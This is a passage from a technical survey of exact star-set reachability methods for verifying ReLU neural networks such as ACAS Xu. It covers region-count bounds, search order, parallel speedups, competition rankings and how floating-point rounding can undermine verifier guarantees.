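Hanin and Rolnick turn this observation into a theorem about random networks. Each neuron's zero set, the inputs where its pre-activation value is zero, is a hyperplane if the neuron is in the first layer. In later layers it is a "bent hyperplane", which is flat except where it bends at the zero sets of earlier neurons. For a network with one input, the number of regions on an interval is at most one plus the total number of times that neurons cross zero. A neuron crosses zero many times only if its pre-activation value oscillates over a wide range, which requires steep gradients, or if it oscillates over a narrow range and the bias happens to fall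 within that range. With random biases and moderate gradients, Hanin and Rolnick expect each neuron to cross zero only a bounded number of times per unit of length.

For D inputs, their Theorem 5 states that the expected number of regions in a cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(T · N)^D / D!

when N is at least D. T is a constant that depends on how steep the gradients are and how concentrated the biases are. The cube must also be larger than a certain size. Depth does not appear in the formula, though it can enter through the gradients. In a standard random initialisation with layers of equal width, their size depends on the ratio of depth to width.

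Hanin and Rolnick also argue, without a full proof, that the average number of regions over the whole input space should be about N^D/D!, as for a single layer. For the randomly generated network from the first section, with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, this formula gives 49³/3!, about 19,600, while the product bound gives 64⁷, about 4.4 × 10¹². Xiang and colleagues found 1,250 polytopes on a bounded input set. For ACAS Xu the formula gives 300⁵/5!, about 2 × 10¹⁰. The hundreds of millions of paths for property 7 are compatible with this figure but are weak evidence for the theory, because that search was incomplete and the networks are trained, not random.

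Training could in principle increase the number of regions, because the constants in the theorem are not guaranteed to stay small. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions during training with a procedure close to the exact star method, adding one neuron at a time and cutting every piece whose corners had pre-activation values of both signs. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons for 2,000 passes through the data to memorise random labels of points in the plane. The count started near the predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 and grew with the amount of data to memorise, but only by a small constant factor. For networks trained on images of handwritten digits, the count in a plane through the input space fell slightly at first and then recovered.

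These experiments all count regions along lines or in planes. They are good evidence that training does not usually produce the extreme constructions, but they don't test the formula in five dimensions, where a factor-of-two error in the effective number of neurons changes the result by a factor of 32.

### What makes the count grow

Only unstable neurons make cuts, so the bound for one layer uses u, the number of neurons that are unstable over the star entering the layer. The table gives the largest number of pieces for several values of u and D.

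| Unstable neurons u | D = 2 | D = 5 | D at least u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 56 | 638 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 211 | 21,700 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 1,276 | 2,369,936 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

With few inputs, the bound grows like a power of u. With five inputs, doubling u from 10 to 20 multiplies the bound by 34. When D is at least u, the bound doubles with each additional unstable neuron. The bound also depends heavily on how many inputs vary. If a property fixes one of the five ACAS Xu inputs at a single value, the bound for the first layer drops from 2,369,936 to 251,176.

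A larger input set contains more cuts and more places where they meet. For large cubes, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is proportional to the volume, so halving every side of a five-dimensional cube divides the bound by 32. A very small box around a typical input meets no cuts, and the method returns one star. Dividing the input set into smaller boxes can therefore give fewer stars per box, but it can't reduce the total, because any region that crosses the border between two boxes produces a star in each.

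Depth adds neurons and also lets one neuron cut the input set in many places, as the network with one input shows. In trained networks, the added neurons seem to matter more. Hanin and Rolnick find about the same number of regions in deep and shallow networks with the same number of neurons. According to Serra and colleagues, a deep network can have more linear regions than every shallow one with the same number of neurons only if that number exceeds the input dimension. With no more neurons than inputs, a single layer can already produce all 2^N patterns.

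The small image classifiers that researchers use in verification experiments often have more inputs than neurons. Tran and colleagues tested the exact method on a network with five hidden layers and 140 neurons in total, trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. For one image of the digit one, they looked for the largest δ such that changing every pixel by up to δ provably leaves the network's answer unchanged. Using the exact method, they proved this for δ = 0.0058, but larger values produced too many stars to fit in memory. If the pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this δ is about one and a half of the 255 grey levels.

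The network has fewer than half as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network. But all 784 pixels vary at once, so the dimension of the input set does not limit the number of pieces, and the only bound left is 2^140, about 1.4 × 10⁴². Increasing δ makes more neurons unstable, and each can double the number of stars.

The individual stars are also much larger than those for ACAS Xu. The box alone has 1,568 constraints on 784 predicate variables, so storing its constraint matrix in full takes about 1.2 million numbers, or roughly 10 MB. Splitting every star in two 17 times would produce more than 100,000 stars, and 100,000 stars of that size take up about a terabyte. NNV may have stored its stars differently in this experiment. For ACAS Xu, the corresponding matrix has only 50 entries.

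Even so, the exact result was better than the approximate ones. On the same network, the approximate star method proved robustness up to 0.0048, and two other approximate methods up to 0.0046. On four larger networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, the exact method did not finish within an hour, while the approximate methods gave an answer.

Bak and colleagues report that their program also handled image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs when the perturbation was small enough, though they give no figures. They still consider path enumeration the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths soon becomes too large. They expect over-approximation with refinement to work better.

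### What complexity theory says about the count

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that a violation is easy to check once found and that the problem is as hard as any in NP. Given the activation pattern of an unsafe input, one LP over a single star confirms that an unsafe input exists, regardless of the other stars. Katz and colleagues proved the hardness by translating 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form, into a verification problem.

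Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) point out in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that this translation uses one network input for each variable of the formula. Harder formulas therefore need more inputs as well as more neurons. The proof does not show how the difficulty grows when the number of inputs is fixed and the number of neurons increases, as it would for larger versions of the ACAS Xu networks.

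For networks with one hidden layer, Ferlez and Shoukry show that the growth is polynomial in the number of neurons n for a fixed number of inputs D. Their algorithm lists the regions that the neurons' hyperplanes cut out of the input space and solves LPs on each region. Its worst-case running time contains the factor n^(D+2)/D!, multiplied by the time for one LP. The exact star method also grows polynomially, since K is at most Σ_{j=0..D} C(n, j) and the method solves at most 2nK range LPs.

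The exponent grows with the number of inputs, from 7 for five inputs to 786 for an MNIST image, so a polynomial bound need not be useful. For a fixed number L of hidden layers of width n, the product bound on K is also polynomial in n, but its exponent is D · L, which is 30 for ACAS Xu. If the depth can grow, there is no polynomial bound on K. Even with one input, the ten-layer network doubles its number of stars at every layer.

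Ferlez and Shoukry prove a second polynomial result for two-level lattice networks, which compute the maximum of several minima of affine functions. Any ReLU network's function can be written in this form, but this does not make every network easy to verify, because the bound depends on the size of the lattice network. A deep network may have exponentially many different affine pieces, and the equivalent lattice network then needs exponentially many neurons.

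A high count does not mean that a verification problem is hard, because K does not depend on the property. Property 1 of ACAS Xu requires the "clear of conflict" score to be at most 1,500, and Bak and colleagues note that on network 1-1 this score stays below 1. A coarse over-approximation can prove the property almost immediately, but the exact method still goes through every star.

Knowing K before starting would help, but Stargalla and colleagues prove that computing it is #P-hard, even for one hidden layer. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, while NP problems involve only deciding whether one exists. Nobody expects a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in #P. Their proof starts from counting the cells of a hyperplane arrangement. Under common assumptions, they also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of linear regions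 to within an exponential factor for networks with two or more hidden layers.

These results also require the number of inputs to grow. With one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, the algorithm of Rada and Černý lists all the cells in polynomial time. Checking whether K is greater than 1 is also easy. The method sends the input star through the network, solving two LPs per neuron, until it reaches either an unstable neuron or the output.

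Stargalla and colleagues show that for three of their six definitions, counting takes only a polynomial amount of memory, although the time may be exponential. For activation patterns, for example, a program can test each pattern in turn with an LP and store only the running total. The exact star method can also save memory by finishing one star before starting the next. The MNIST run failed because the program held a whole layer's stars in memory, but a program that worked through them one at a time would have run out of time instead.

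## Whole networks: order of work, parallel processors and results

The work a network takes depends largely on the sign tests and the number of stars. Any order of work that takes every star through every neuron gives the same output stars, but the order affects how much memory the program needs and how soon it finds a violation.

### Layer by layer or star by star

The splits form a tree with the input star at the root and the output stars at the leaves. The 2019 algorithm by Tran and colleagues pushes every star through one layer before starting the next, and it checks safety only when the whole reachable set is ready. This order is close to breadth-first search. Depth-first search instead follows one star all the way to the output, checks it against the unsafe region, and only then returns to a star left waiting at an earlier split.

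Bak and colleagues store each waiting star with its position, which is the layer and neuron to process next. Always continuing with the star in the latest position gives depth-first search, and always choosing the earliest gives breadth-first search. They compared the two on the 180 ACAS Xu cases with the usual ten-minute limit, using the Copy version of the sign test. Breadth-first search solved 90 cases and depth-first search solved 124.

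Breadth-first search solved every case of properties 3 and 4 and no case of properties 1 and 2. Depth-first search solved the same 90 cases and 34 others, all violations of property 2. On safe cases the order hardly matters, because both searches must process every star. On property 3 and network 1-1, for example, breadth-first search took 561 seconds and depth-first search took 526. On network 1-7, however, which violates property 3, the times were 8 and 0.7 seconds. The difference was largest on property 2 and network 2-2, where depth-first search found a violation in 0.7 seconds and breadth-first search found none in ten minutes.

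Breadth-first search does nearly all of its work before it can check the first output star. Depth-first search checks output stars from the start, so it can stop early if some of them are unsafe. If K_u of the K output stars are unsafe and they appear in random order, the first unsafe one comes on average at position (K + 1)/(K_u + 1). This is about the seventh star for the violated property that Tran and colleagues made up for network 2-8, where 60 of 421 stars were unsafe. In practice the order is not random, because stars that separate late in the tree come from neighbouring inputs. Unsafe stars therefore tend to appear in clusters, and a search that starts in a part of the tree without any can take much longer.

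### At most one waiting star per split

Depth-first search also needs far less memory, because the number of waiting stars never exceeds the number of splits between the input star and the star the program is working on.

The proof is by induction over the steps of the search. At the start there are no splits and no waiting stars. When the current star splits, the program continues with one piece and leaves the other waiting, so the number of splits on the current path and the number of waiting stars both rise by one. A step at a stable neuron changes neither number. When the current star reaches the output, the program takes the most recent waiting star, which is the other piece from some split on the path it has just finished. The new path follows the old one up to that split, then takes the other side. That split no longer has a waiting star, and each earlier split on the path still has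 at most one, so the bound still holds.

In the four-neuron example, the program splits at neurons 1, 2 and 3 on its way to the piece (+, +, +). Each split leaves one star waiting, and these three are the most that wait at any time. The layer-by-layer program holds all seven stars at once.

For ACAS Xu, depth-first search keeps at most 300 stars waiting, which would take up about 5 MB even if each had the maximum of 310 constraints. Holding all 484,555 stars of property 2 on network 4-2 takes about 2.3 GB if each has 50 constraints. The difference matters more for the MNIST network with 140 neurons from the previous section, where a single star takes up about 11 MB. Depth-first search would need at most about 1.5 GB for the waiting stars, but the computation would still take impractically long.

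A program that discards each output star after checking it has to recompute the stars to check a new property on the same input set. Tran and colleagues keep the whole reachable set, so they can check further properties without repeating the computation. This can save a lot of time because computing the reachable set took 95% of their verification time on average, and the safety check took the rest.

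### Sharing the work between processors

Each star can be processed independently of the others, so Tran and colleagues divide the stars entering each layer among the processors. On network 2-8 and property 3 (in their numbering), their program took 790 seconds on one core, 80 seconds on ten and 31 seconds on 90. The speedup was almost tenfold on ten cores but only about 25-fold on 90.

Two features of the scheme probably explain the loss. The first layer receives a single star, so only one processor works on it, and at the end of every layer the processors that finish early wait for the slowest. Network 2-8 also ends with only 421 stars, fewer than five per core, so a few slow stars can keep the other cores waiting.

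The program by Bak and colleagues avoids the waiting at the end of a layer. Each thread keeps its own list of waiting stars and searches it depth first. From time to time, the threads post the lengths of their lists in shared memory. If one thread runs out of work, the others move some of their waiting stars to a shared queue, and the idle thread continues with those. The memory bound applies to each thread separately, apart from the stars moved between threads.

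They tested this on property 2 and network 4-2, where every tool in an earlier evaluation had run out of memory or exceeded a 55-minute limit. With one thread on a laptop, the program processed all 484,555 stars in 655 seconds, or about 1.4 milliseconds per star. A rented server with 48 physical cores took about 15 seconds. The ratio of 44 reflects the server's different processor as well as its extra cores. On each machine, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time until every physical core was in use. Running two threads per core reduced it much less. Even on all cores, the program spent about 90% of its time on the stars and the rest managing shared data.

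The speed-up is unpredictable when the network is unsafe. The table gives times in seconds on the laptop, which has six physical cores and ran 12 threads.

| Property and network | Result | One thread | 12 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1, network 1-1 | safe | 50 | 10 |
| Property 2, network 3-3 | safe | 409 | 83 |
| Property 2, network 5-9 | unsafe | 61 | 1 |
| Property 2, network 2-9 | unsafe | 94 | 2 |
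| Property 2, network 1-3 | unsafe | 26 | 21 |
| Property 2, network 3-6 | unsafe | 2 | 5 |

On the two safe networks, 12 threads are about five times as fast as one, which is close to the number of cores. On networks 5-9 and 2-9, 12 threads are about 50 times as fast as one. Several threads search different parts of the tree at once, so one of them may reach an unsafe star long before a single thread would. On network 3-6, the change of order made the parallel search slower than a single thread.

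### Results from 2019

Tran and colleagues compared the star method with Reluplex and the older polyhedron method on 17 ACAS Xu cases. They ran the star and polyhedron methods on 90 cores of a 96-core Amazon server. On average, the star method was 18.9 times as fast as Reluplex, with individual ratios from 4 to 62, and more than 70 times as fast as the polyhedron method. The second figure is a lower bound because the polyhedron method exceeded its one-hour limit on seven cases. On the other ten, the star method was 36 to 80 times as fast as the polyhedron method.

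The comparison with polyhedra is fair, since both methods had the same number of cores and differed mainly in how they stored the sets. The star method had more hardware than Reluplex, which uses only one core. It was 18.9 times as fast with 90 cores, so it used up to 4.8 times as much processor time. In the single-core test on network 2-8, the star method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. Its advantage over Reluplex in 2019 was that it could use many processors at once.

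### Results from 2020

Bak and colleagues then combined depth-first search, the stored point, early ranges, the contracted zonotope and 12 threads. On the laptop, this version of nnenum solved all 180 cases of properties 1 to 4. The slowest case, property 1 on network 4-6, took 408 seconds.

They ran three other tools on the same laptop: the exact star method in NNV; Marabou, the successor to Reluplex; and Neurify, which encloses the network's outputs using intervals and splits the intervals further where the enclosure is too loose. The table counts the cases each tool finished in ten minutes.

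| Property | nnenum | NNV (exact) | Neurify | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 15 |
| 2 | 45 | 0 | 38 | 24 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 32 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 41 |
| Total | 180 | 90 | 173 | 112 |

Neurify was faster than nnenum on every network for property 1, taking 0.1 to 47 seconds compared with 10 to 408 for nnenum. It was also faster on most of the easy cases of the other properties, partly because nnenum needs about 0.6 seconds to start Python, and Neurify, a C++ program, solved 80 cases in that time. On the other properties together, nnenum solved more cases than Neurify for any time limit above about two seconds. All seven cases that Neurify did not solve were from property 2, and nnenum solved them in 1 to 125 seconds.

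The original test set has six more properties, each defined for a single network. The next table gives the times in seconds. Property 6 has two separate input boxes, which Bak and colleagues ran as two cases.

| Property and network | Result | nnenum | Neurify | NNV (exact) | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, network 1-1 | safe | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6, first box, network 1-1 | safe | 67 | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
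| 6, second box, network 1-1 | safe | 76 | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| 7, network 1-9 | unsafe | 5,948 | 804 | no result | no result |
| 8, network 2-9 | unsafe | 0.7 | 64 | no result | no result |
| 9, network 3-3 | safe | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10, network 4-5 | safe | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

On property 9, nnenum and NNV went through the same 338,600 stars, but nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV 12,576. The factor of 143 therefore comes from the implementation and the faster sign tests. Bak and colleagues also ran ERAN, a tool that combines zonotopes with mixed-integer programming. It took 318 seconds, excluding the time someone needed to find its preset division of the input set into 6,300 regions. Over-approximation with refinement was thus much faster than enumeration in NNV but slower than enumeration in nnenum, so which method looks better on this property depends on the enumeration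 tool used.

Times from different papers are even harder to compare. The 2019 paper reports 80 seconds for the exact star method on ten cores, for network 2-8 and the property numbered 3 in that paper. In the 2020 paper, NNV's exact method took 2 seconds on this network for property 3 and 8 seconds for property 4, on a six-core laptop. Whichever of these matches the 2019 property, the times differ by a factor of about ten or more. The method is the same, so most of the difference must come from the machine, the version of the program or the LP solver. For the same reason, the ratios cannot be multiplied. Multiplying the factor of 18.9 over Reluplex by the further factor of 143 would make nnenum about 2,700 times as fast as Reluplex, but no experiment has measured this.

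### Why a distant unsafe region does not help enumeration

The exact method processes every star even for property 1, although a rough enclosure is enough to prove that property because its limit is so far from the outputs. Neurify can stop as soon as it has such an enclosure.

The four-neuron example can show how the work depends on the limit. Neurons 1 and 3 are in the same layer there, with x₁ = α₁ and x₃ = α₁ + α₂ − 0.5, and both inputs α₁ and α₂ range from −1 to 1. Suppose that y₃ − y₁ must stay below some limit. Its exact maximum over the input box is 0.5. The triangle constraints of the approximate star method (y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and the sloping upper line) give these upper bounds on y₃ − y₁:

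- over the whole box, 1.125;
- over the half with x₁ ≤ 0, 0.5, and over the half with x₁ ≥ 0, 1;
- over the two halves of that second piece, 0.75 where x₂ ≥ 0 and 0.25 where x₂ ≤ 0.

For the first bound, x₃ ranges from −2.5 to 1.5 over the whole box, so the sloping line gives y₃ ≤ 1.5(x₃ + 2.5)/4 = 0.375(α₁ + α₂ + 2). Together with y₁ ≥ max(0, α₁), this allows y₃ − y₁ to reach at most 1.125, at α = (0, 1). If a program splits only those pieces whose bound reaches the limit, it does the following amount of work:

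| Limit on y₃ − y₁ | Splits | Final pieces | Enclosures computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Exact enumeration, any limit | 6 | 7 | 0 |

As the limit moves away from the exact maximum, refinement needs fewer splits, while enumeration always needs six. The last column shows the extra work that refinement requires. Each failed enclosure is wasted work, so when the unsafe region is so close that almost every enclosure fails, refinement does nearly all the work of enumeration and also computes the enclosures.

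### Splitting only where an over-approximation fails

Bak and colleagues consider pure enumeration the wrong approach for large perception networks. In their results, however, it sometimes beat over-approximation and refinement even on cases with very many paths, which is a reason not to abandon it too early. The 2021 version of nnenum combines the two approaches. According to the 2024 competition report by Brix and colleagues, it uses several levels of abstraction and remains complete.

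The combined search keeps the tree of splits but tries to cut off branches. Before splitting a star, the program computes a set that encloses every output the remaining neurons could produce from it. If this enclosure does not intersect the unsafe region, neither can any output star further down the branch, so the program drops the branch. If it does, the star may contain a real violation, or the enclosure may be too loose. To look for a violation, the program can take a point in the intersection, read off the values of the original predicate variables, and run the network on the corresponding input. If the output is unsafe, the search ends. Otherwise the program splits the star at the next unstable neuron and repeats the process on both pieces.

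This search is complete because each split fixes the sign of one more neuron on its branch. After at most N splits on a branch, no neuron is left to approximate, so the enclosure is the exact output star. In the worst case, the program therefore does the full enumeration. With several levels of abstraction, it can first try an enclosure that is fast to compute, such as a zonotope, and use a tighter one, which needs LPs, only if the first fails.

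The same idea appears in two other star-based tools. NeVer2 branches on an unstable neuron only if its approximation meets the unsafe region and it finds no counterexample there. Limiting the time or the depth of the search tree makes this method faster but incomplete. NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a violation, and leaves the exact method until last. According to its developers, each stage starts again with the whole problem, whereas nnenum can use a rough enclosure on one branch and exact splitting on another.

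### Other exact methods

The star method needs LPs because it does not store the corners of each piece. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) instead represents each piece as a face lattice, which records its corners, edges and larger faces, and which of these lie on which others. An affine map moves the corners and leaves the lattice unchanged. A neuron's range runs from its smallest to its largest value at the corners, so computing it does not require an LP solver.

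In the four-neuron example, the (+, +) square has the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), where x₃ is −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Only the value at (0, 0) is negative, so the cut x₃ = 0 crosses the two edges that meet there. Interpolating along these edges gives the new corners (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The cut splits the square into a triangle and a pentagon, the same two pieces that the star method finds.

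The weakness of face lattices is the number of corners. A box with five inputs has 32, and by a standard theorem of polytope geometry, a piece with 50 constraints on five variables has at most 2,162. But an input set in which all 784 pixels of an MNIST image vary has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to store, whereas a star describes it with 1,568 constraints. Face lattices are therefore an alternative to stars for networks like ACAS Xu, but not for networks that take images.

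*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) moves from one finished piece to the next without building a tree of splits. The search starts at some input and records its activation pattern. With all signs fixed, every pre-activation value in the network is a linear function of the input, so each neuron gives one linear inequality. For each inequality, an LP determines whether it forms part of the piece's border. Crossing that part of the border changes the neuron's sign and leads to the neighbouring piece, except when several neurons change sign on the same border. The search ends when no unvisited neighbours remain.

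On the four-neuron example, the star method with a stored point solves 15 LPs. The traversal solves 28, one for each of four inequalities on each of seven pieces. The star method needs fewer because pieces with the same first few signs share the tests for those neurons. The pieces have nine borders between them, and the traversal crosses each border from both sides, so 12 of its 18 crossings lead to a piece it has already found. It also has to store a list of visited patterns, but this is small, about 18 MB for 484,555 patterns of 300 signs.

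The advantage of the traversal is that every step yields a finished piece close to the previous one. To check whether a violation exists near a particular input, it can start there and work outwards, while the star method divides the whole input set in an order unrelated to distance.

Other exact tools check one property at a time without listing the pieces. A mixed-integer solver gives each neuron a 0-or-1 variable for its sign. Reluplex and Marabou represent each neuron by two variables, its input and its output, and modify the simplex method to enforce the ReLU relation between them. Both approaches can skip sign combinations that don't matter for the property, but they don't produce the reachable set or the complete set of unsafe inputs.

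### Star-based tools in the verification competition

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost, which avoids some of the problems with comparing times from different papers. For each benchmark (a group of related cases), the best tool receives 100 points and the others score in proportion. Tools get the same credit for solving a case however long they take, provided they finish within the time limit. The table gives the places of the star-based tools in the last three years.

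| Tool | 2024 (8 tools) | 2025 (7 tools) | 2026 (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| NeVer2 | 6 | did not take part | did not take part |
| n2v | did not take part | did not take part | 8 |
| vibecheck | did not take part | did not take part | 2 |

StarV, another star-based verification tool, does not appear among the participants in any of the three years. α,β-CROWN won each time. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor (GPU) and splits neurons where the bounds are too loose.

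In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 points, NNV 796.4 and nnenum 740.3. NNV and nnenum swap places under a second scoring rule, which tolerates tiny rounding differences in counterexamples. NNV entered 15 of the 16 regular benchmarks and averaged about 53 points on each, while nnenum entered 11, averaged about 67 and solved more cases overall (1,596 against 1,101).

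nnenum's fall to eleventh place in 2026 has a similar explanation, at least in part. The regular track grew to 24 benchmarks and nnenum entered 12 of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), so it could not have earned more than half the points. It also runs without a GPU, unlike most of the tools ranked above it.

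NNV's competition rankings are weak evidence about the exact star method, because NNV combines exact stars with approximations, a search for counterexamples, and a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The statistical method is the only part of NNV that uses the GPU. ACAS Xu now accounts for 186 of the 3,373 cases in the regular track, with a time limit of 116 seconds per case. In the 2020 experiments on the laptop, 162 of the 180 cases of properties 1 to 4 finished within that time, and 17 of the other 18 belonged to property 1. The competition's larger machines should help with these slower cases.

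Another benchmark, Relusplitter, takes existing cases, some with ACAS Xu networks, and rewrites each network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The exact method may then have to produce many more stars to find the same outputs.

Tools can combine methods, and the results suggest that they should. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a dissertation chapter in which NNV means the field of neural network verification, analyses the 2022 competition. On fully connected networks, nnenum and another strong tool, PeregriNN, each solved many cases that the other did not.

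Newer star-based tools are moving towards batch processing and GPUs. The group behind NNV first entered n2v, a Python successor to the MATLAB toolbox, in 2026. It offers exact and approximate star methods, integrates with the machine learning library PyTorch, and passes LPs in batches to HiGHS, a free solver. Batching is useful for the exact method because it generates many small, independent LPs, though Ladner and colleagues report no separate timing for the batches. NNV's star methods still run on CPUs.

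Bak's group moved further away from pure enumeration. Its tool vibecheck, written by the AI programming tool Claude Code over two months, came second in 2026. It uses stars, zonotopes, linear bounds with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming and a GPU-based search that handles the splitting. Its ranking is evidence for the combination but does not show how much the stars contribute.

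## Rounding error and what "exact" guarantees

The proofs in the earlier sections assume real numbers, but the programs compute with floating-point numbers, usually in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits. Each operation can therefore introduce a relative error of up to 2⁻⁵³, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The order of operations also matters. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ twice gives 2⁵³, while adding 2 once gives the correct 2⁵³ + 2.

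LP solvers have tolerances much larger than floating-point rounding error. They accept a point that violates a constraint by less than a set amount, commonly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. Bak and colleagues state that they did not consider rounding errors, mostly because they lacked a fast LP solver that rounds outward (lower bounds down, upper bounds up). They add that Reluplex, Marabou, ERAN and NNV also rely on numeric LP solving.

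### Which errors lose outputs

Rounding errors can enter at five steps. At each step, an error in one direction slows the program or raises a false alarm, and an error in the other direction can make it miss real outputs.

| Step | Harmless direction | Harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map | a stable neuron seems unstable | outputs shift, and a sign change can disappear |
| Zonotope sum | range too wide, so one more LP | range too narrow, so an unstable neuron counts as stable |
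| LP for a range | range too wide, so one more split | range too narrow, so an unstable neuron counts as stable |
| Emptiness test | an empty piece stays | a piece with points in it disappears |
| Safety check | a false violation | a missed violation |

The affine map has the smallest errors. Each entry of Wc + b for a 50-neuron layer is a sum of 51 terms, so its error is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ times the sum of the terms' absolute values. This error carries over to the cut but leaves no gap between the two pieces. Both constraints use the same stored c_i and V_i, and changing a sign involves no rounding, so every α still satisfies at least one of them.

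The zonotope sum has rounding errors of similar size, but a program can make it safe by rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up.

In the range LPs, two tolerances work in opposite directions. The tolerance on the constraints enlarges the star slightly, which only widens the range. The tolerance on the objective lets the solver stop when no move improves the value fast enough, which can narrow the range. Suppose that α₁ and α₂ lie between −1 and 1, that both tolerances are 10⁻⁷, and that

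x = 1 + 4 × 10⁻⁸ + α₁ + 6 × 10⁻⁸ α₂.

The true minimum is −2 × 10⁻⁸, at (−1, −1). A solver that starts at (1, 1) moves α₁ to −1, where x = 10⁻⁷. It may stop there, because changing α₂ lowers x at a rate of only 6 × 10⁻⁸. (Solvers often rescale a problem first, which can change the outcome.) If it does stop, the program treats the neuron as stable and positive. But x is negative on a triangle of inputs where α₁ lies within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of −1 and α₂ lies between −1 and −2/3. On this triangle the program passes on negative values, as low as −2 × 10⁻⁸, where the ReLU gives 0.

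Such a mistake has a limited effect on the output. A ReLU never increases the difference between two values, and an affine map multiplies it by at most the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. If that sum is at most 10 in each of five further affine maps, an error of 2 × 10⁻⁸ grows to at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁵ = 0.002. Every real output then lies within 0.002 of the computed set, so a "safe" verdict still holds if the set is more than 0.002 from the unsafe region. Losing a thin piece has a similar effect, because the network is continuous and the lost outputs lie close to those of neighbouring pieces.

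If a solver wrongly reports a large piece as empty, there is no such limit. Numerical trouble inside a solver can cause this mistake, but the constraint tolerance does not, because it makes the solver accept too much. Brix and colleagues record a related failure in the 2024 competition version of Marabou. On a benchmark of vision transformers (image networks with more complicated operations than ReLU), Gurobi could report "Infeasible" for cases where counterexamples should exist. Those problems were not plain LPs like those the star method solves, so the same failure may not occur in the star method.

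If the LPs are correct, the stored point can cause only unnecessary work. If it lies slightly outside the star, the neuron's input at that point may have a sign that it never has inside the star. The program then splits a star that it could have left whole, and the extra piece is empty or very thin.

### Pieces that only touch the cut

When a range ends exactly at zero, rounding can decide whether the program splits. Suppose that x = α₁ + α₂ − 0.3, with α₁ at most 0.1 and α₂ at most 0.2. The maximum is zero, so the neuron is stable and negative. In double precision, adding the terms from left to right gives 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and starting with −0.3 gives 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. The second result is the exact sum of the three stored numbers, which differ slightly from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 because the computer cannot represent those values exactly. The neuron is therefore unstable for the stored numbers.

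Neither choice does noticeable harm. If the program splits, it carries one extra star through the remaining neurons, and that star's permitted α₁ and α₂ vary by no more than about 10⁻¹⁷. If it doesn't split, it ignores values of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. Where x is exactly zero, the choice makes no difference.

The result of the safety check can depend on whether the output set just touches the unsafe region. In the four-neuron example, the exact maximum of y₃ − y₁ is 0.5. If outputs with y₃ − y₁ ≥ 0.5 are unsafe, the network violates the property, but only at the edge of the unsafe region. If the limit is 0.50000005 instead, the network is safe, but a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ may accept α₂ = 1 and report a violation. Running the network on that input gives 0.5, which is below the limit, so the reported violation is false.

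### Attacks on verifiers

Even a reachable set computed without error describes a network that uses exact real arithmetic. The deployed network also rounds, in ways that depend on the software and processor.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the problem into a mixed-integer program for Gurobi. They took images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened them until the proof only just succeeded. They then asked the verifier for the input closest to a violation and added random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network's convolution layers, or 320 cases. In 82 of these, they found an image that the running network misclassified within the region MIPVerify had certified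 as robust. The attack succeeded in half of the 64 cases that used the Winograd algorithm, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors.

This attack failed against CROWN, an incomplete verifier that computes linear bounds. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are loose enough to absorb small errors. Exact methods lack this slack and accept networks that only just satisfy the property, so rounding errors are more likely to change their verdicts.

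Jia and Rinard did fool CROWN with a network they designed. It contains a neuron u whose largest pre-activation value is exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic it never becomes active. The network's two outputs are u and the constant 10⁻⁷, and the larger one determines the class. CROWN proved that the class never changes, but in all five implementations rounding errors pushed u above 10⁻⁷ for some input. A star program would probably give the same "safe" verdict, though Jia and Rinard did not test one. This is because the exact range of u ends at zero, and because the star's basis matrix also holds products of weight matrices, whereas the running network multiplies layer by layer.

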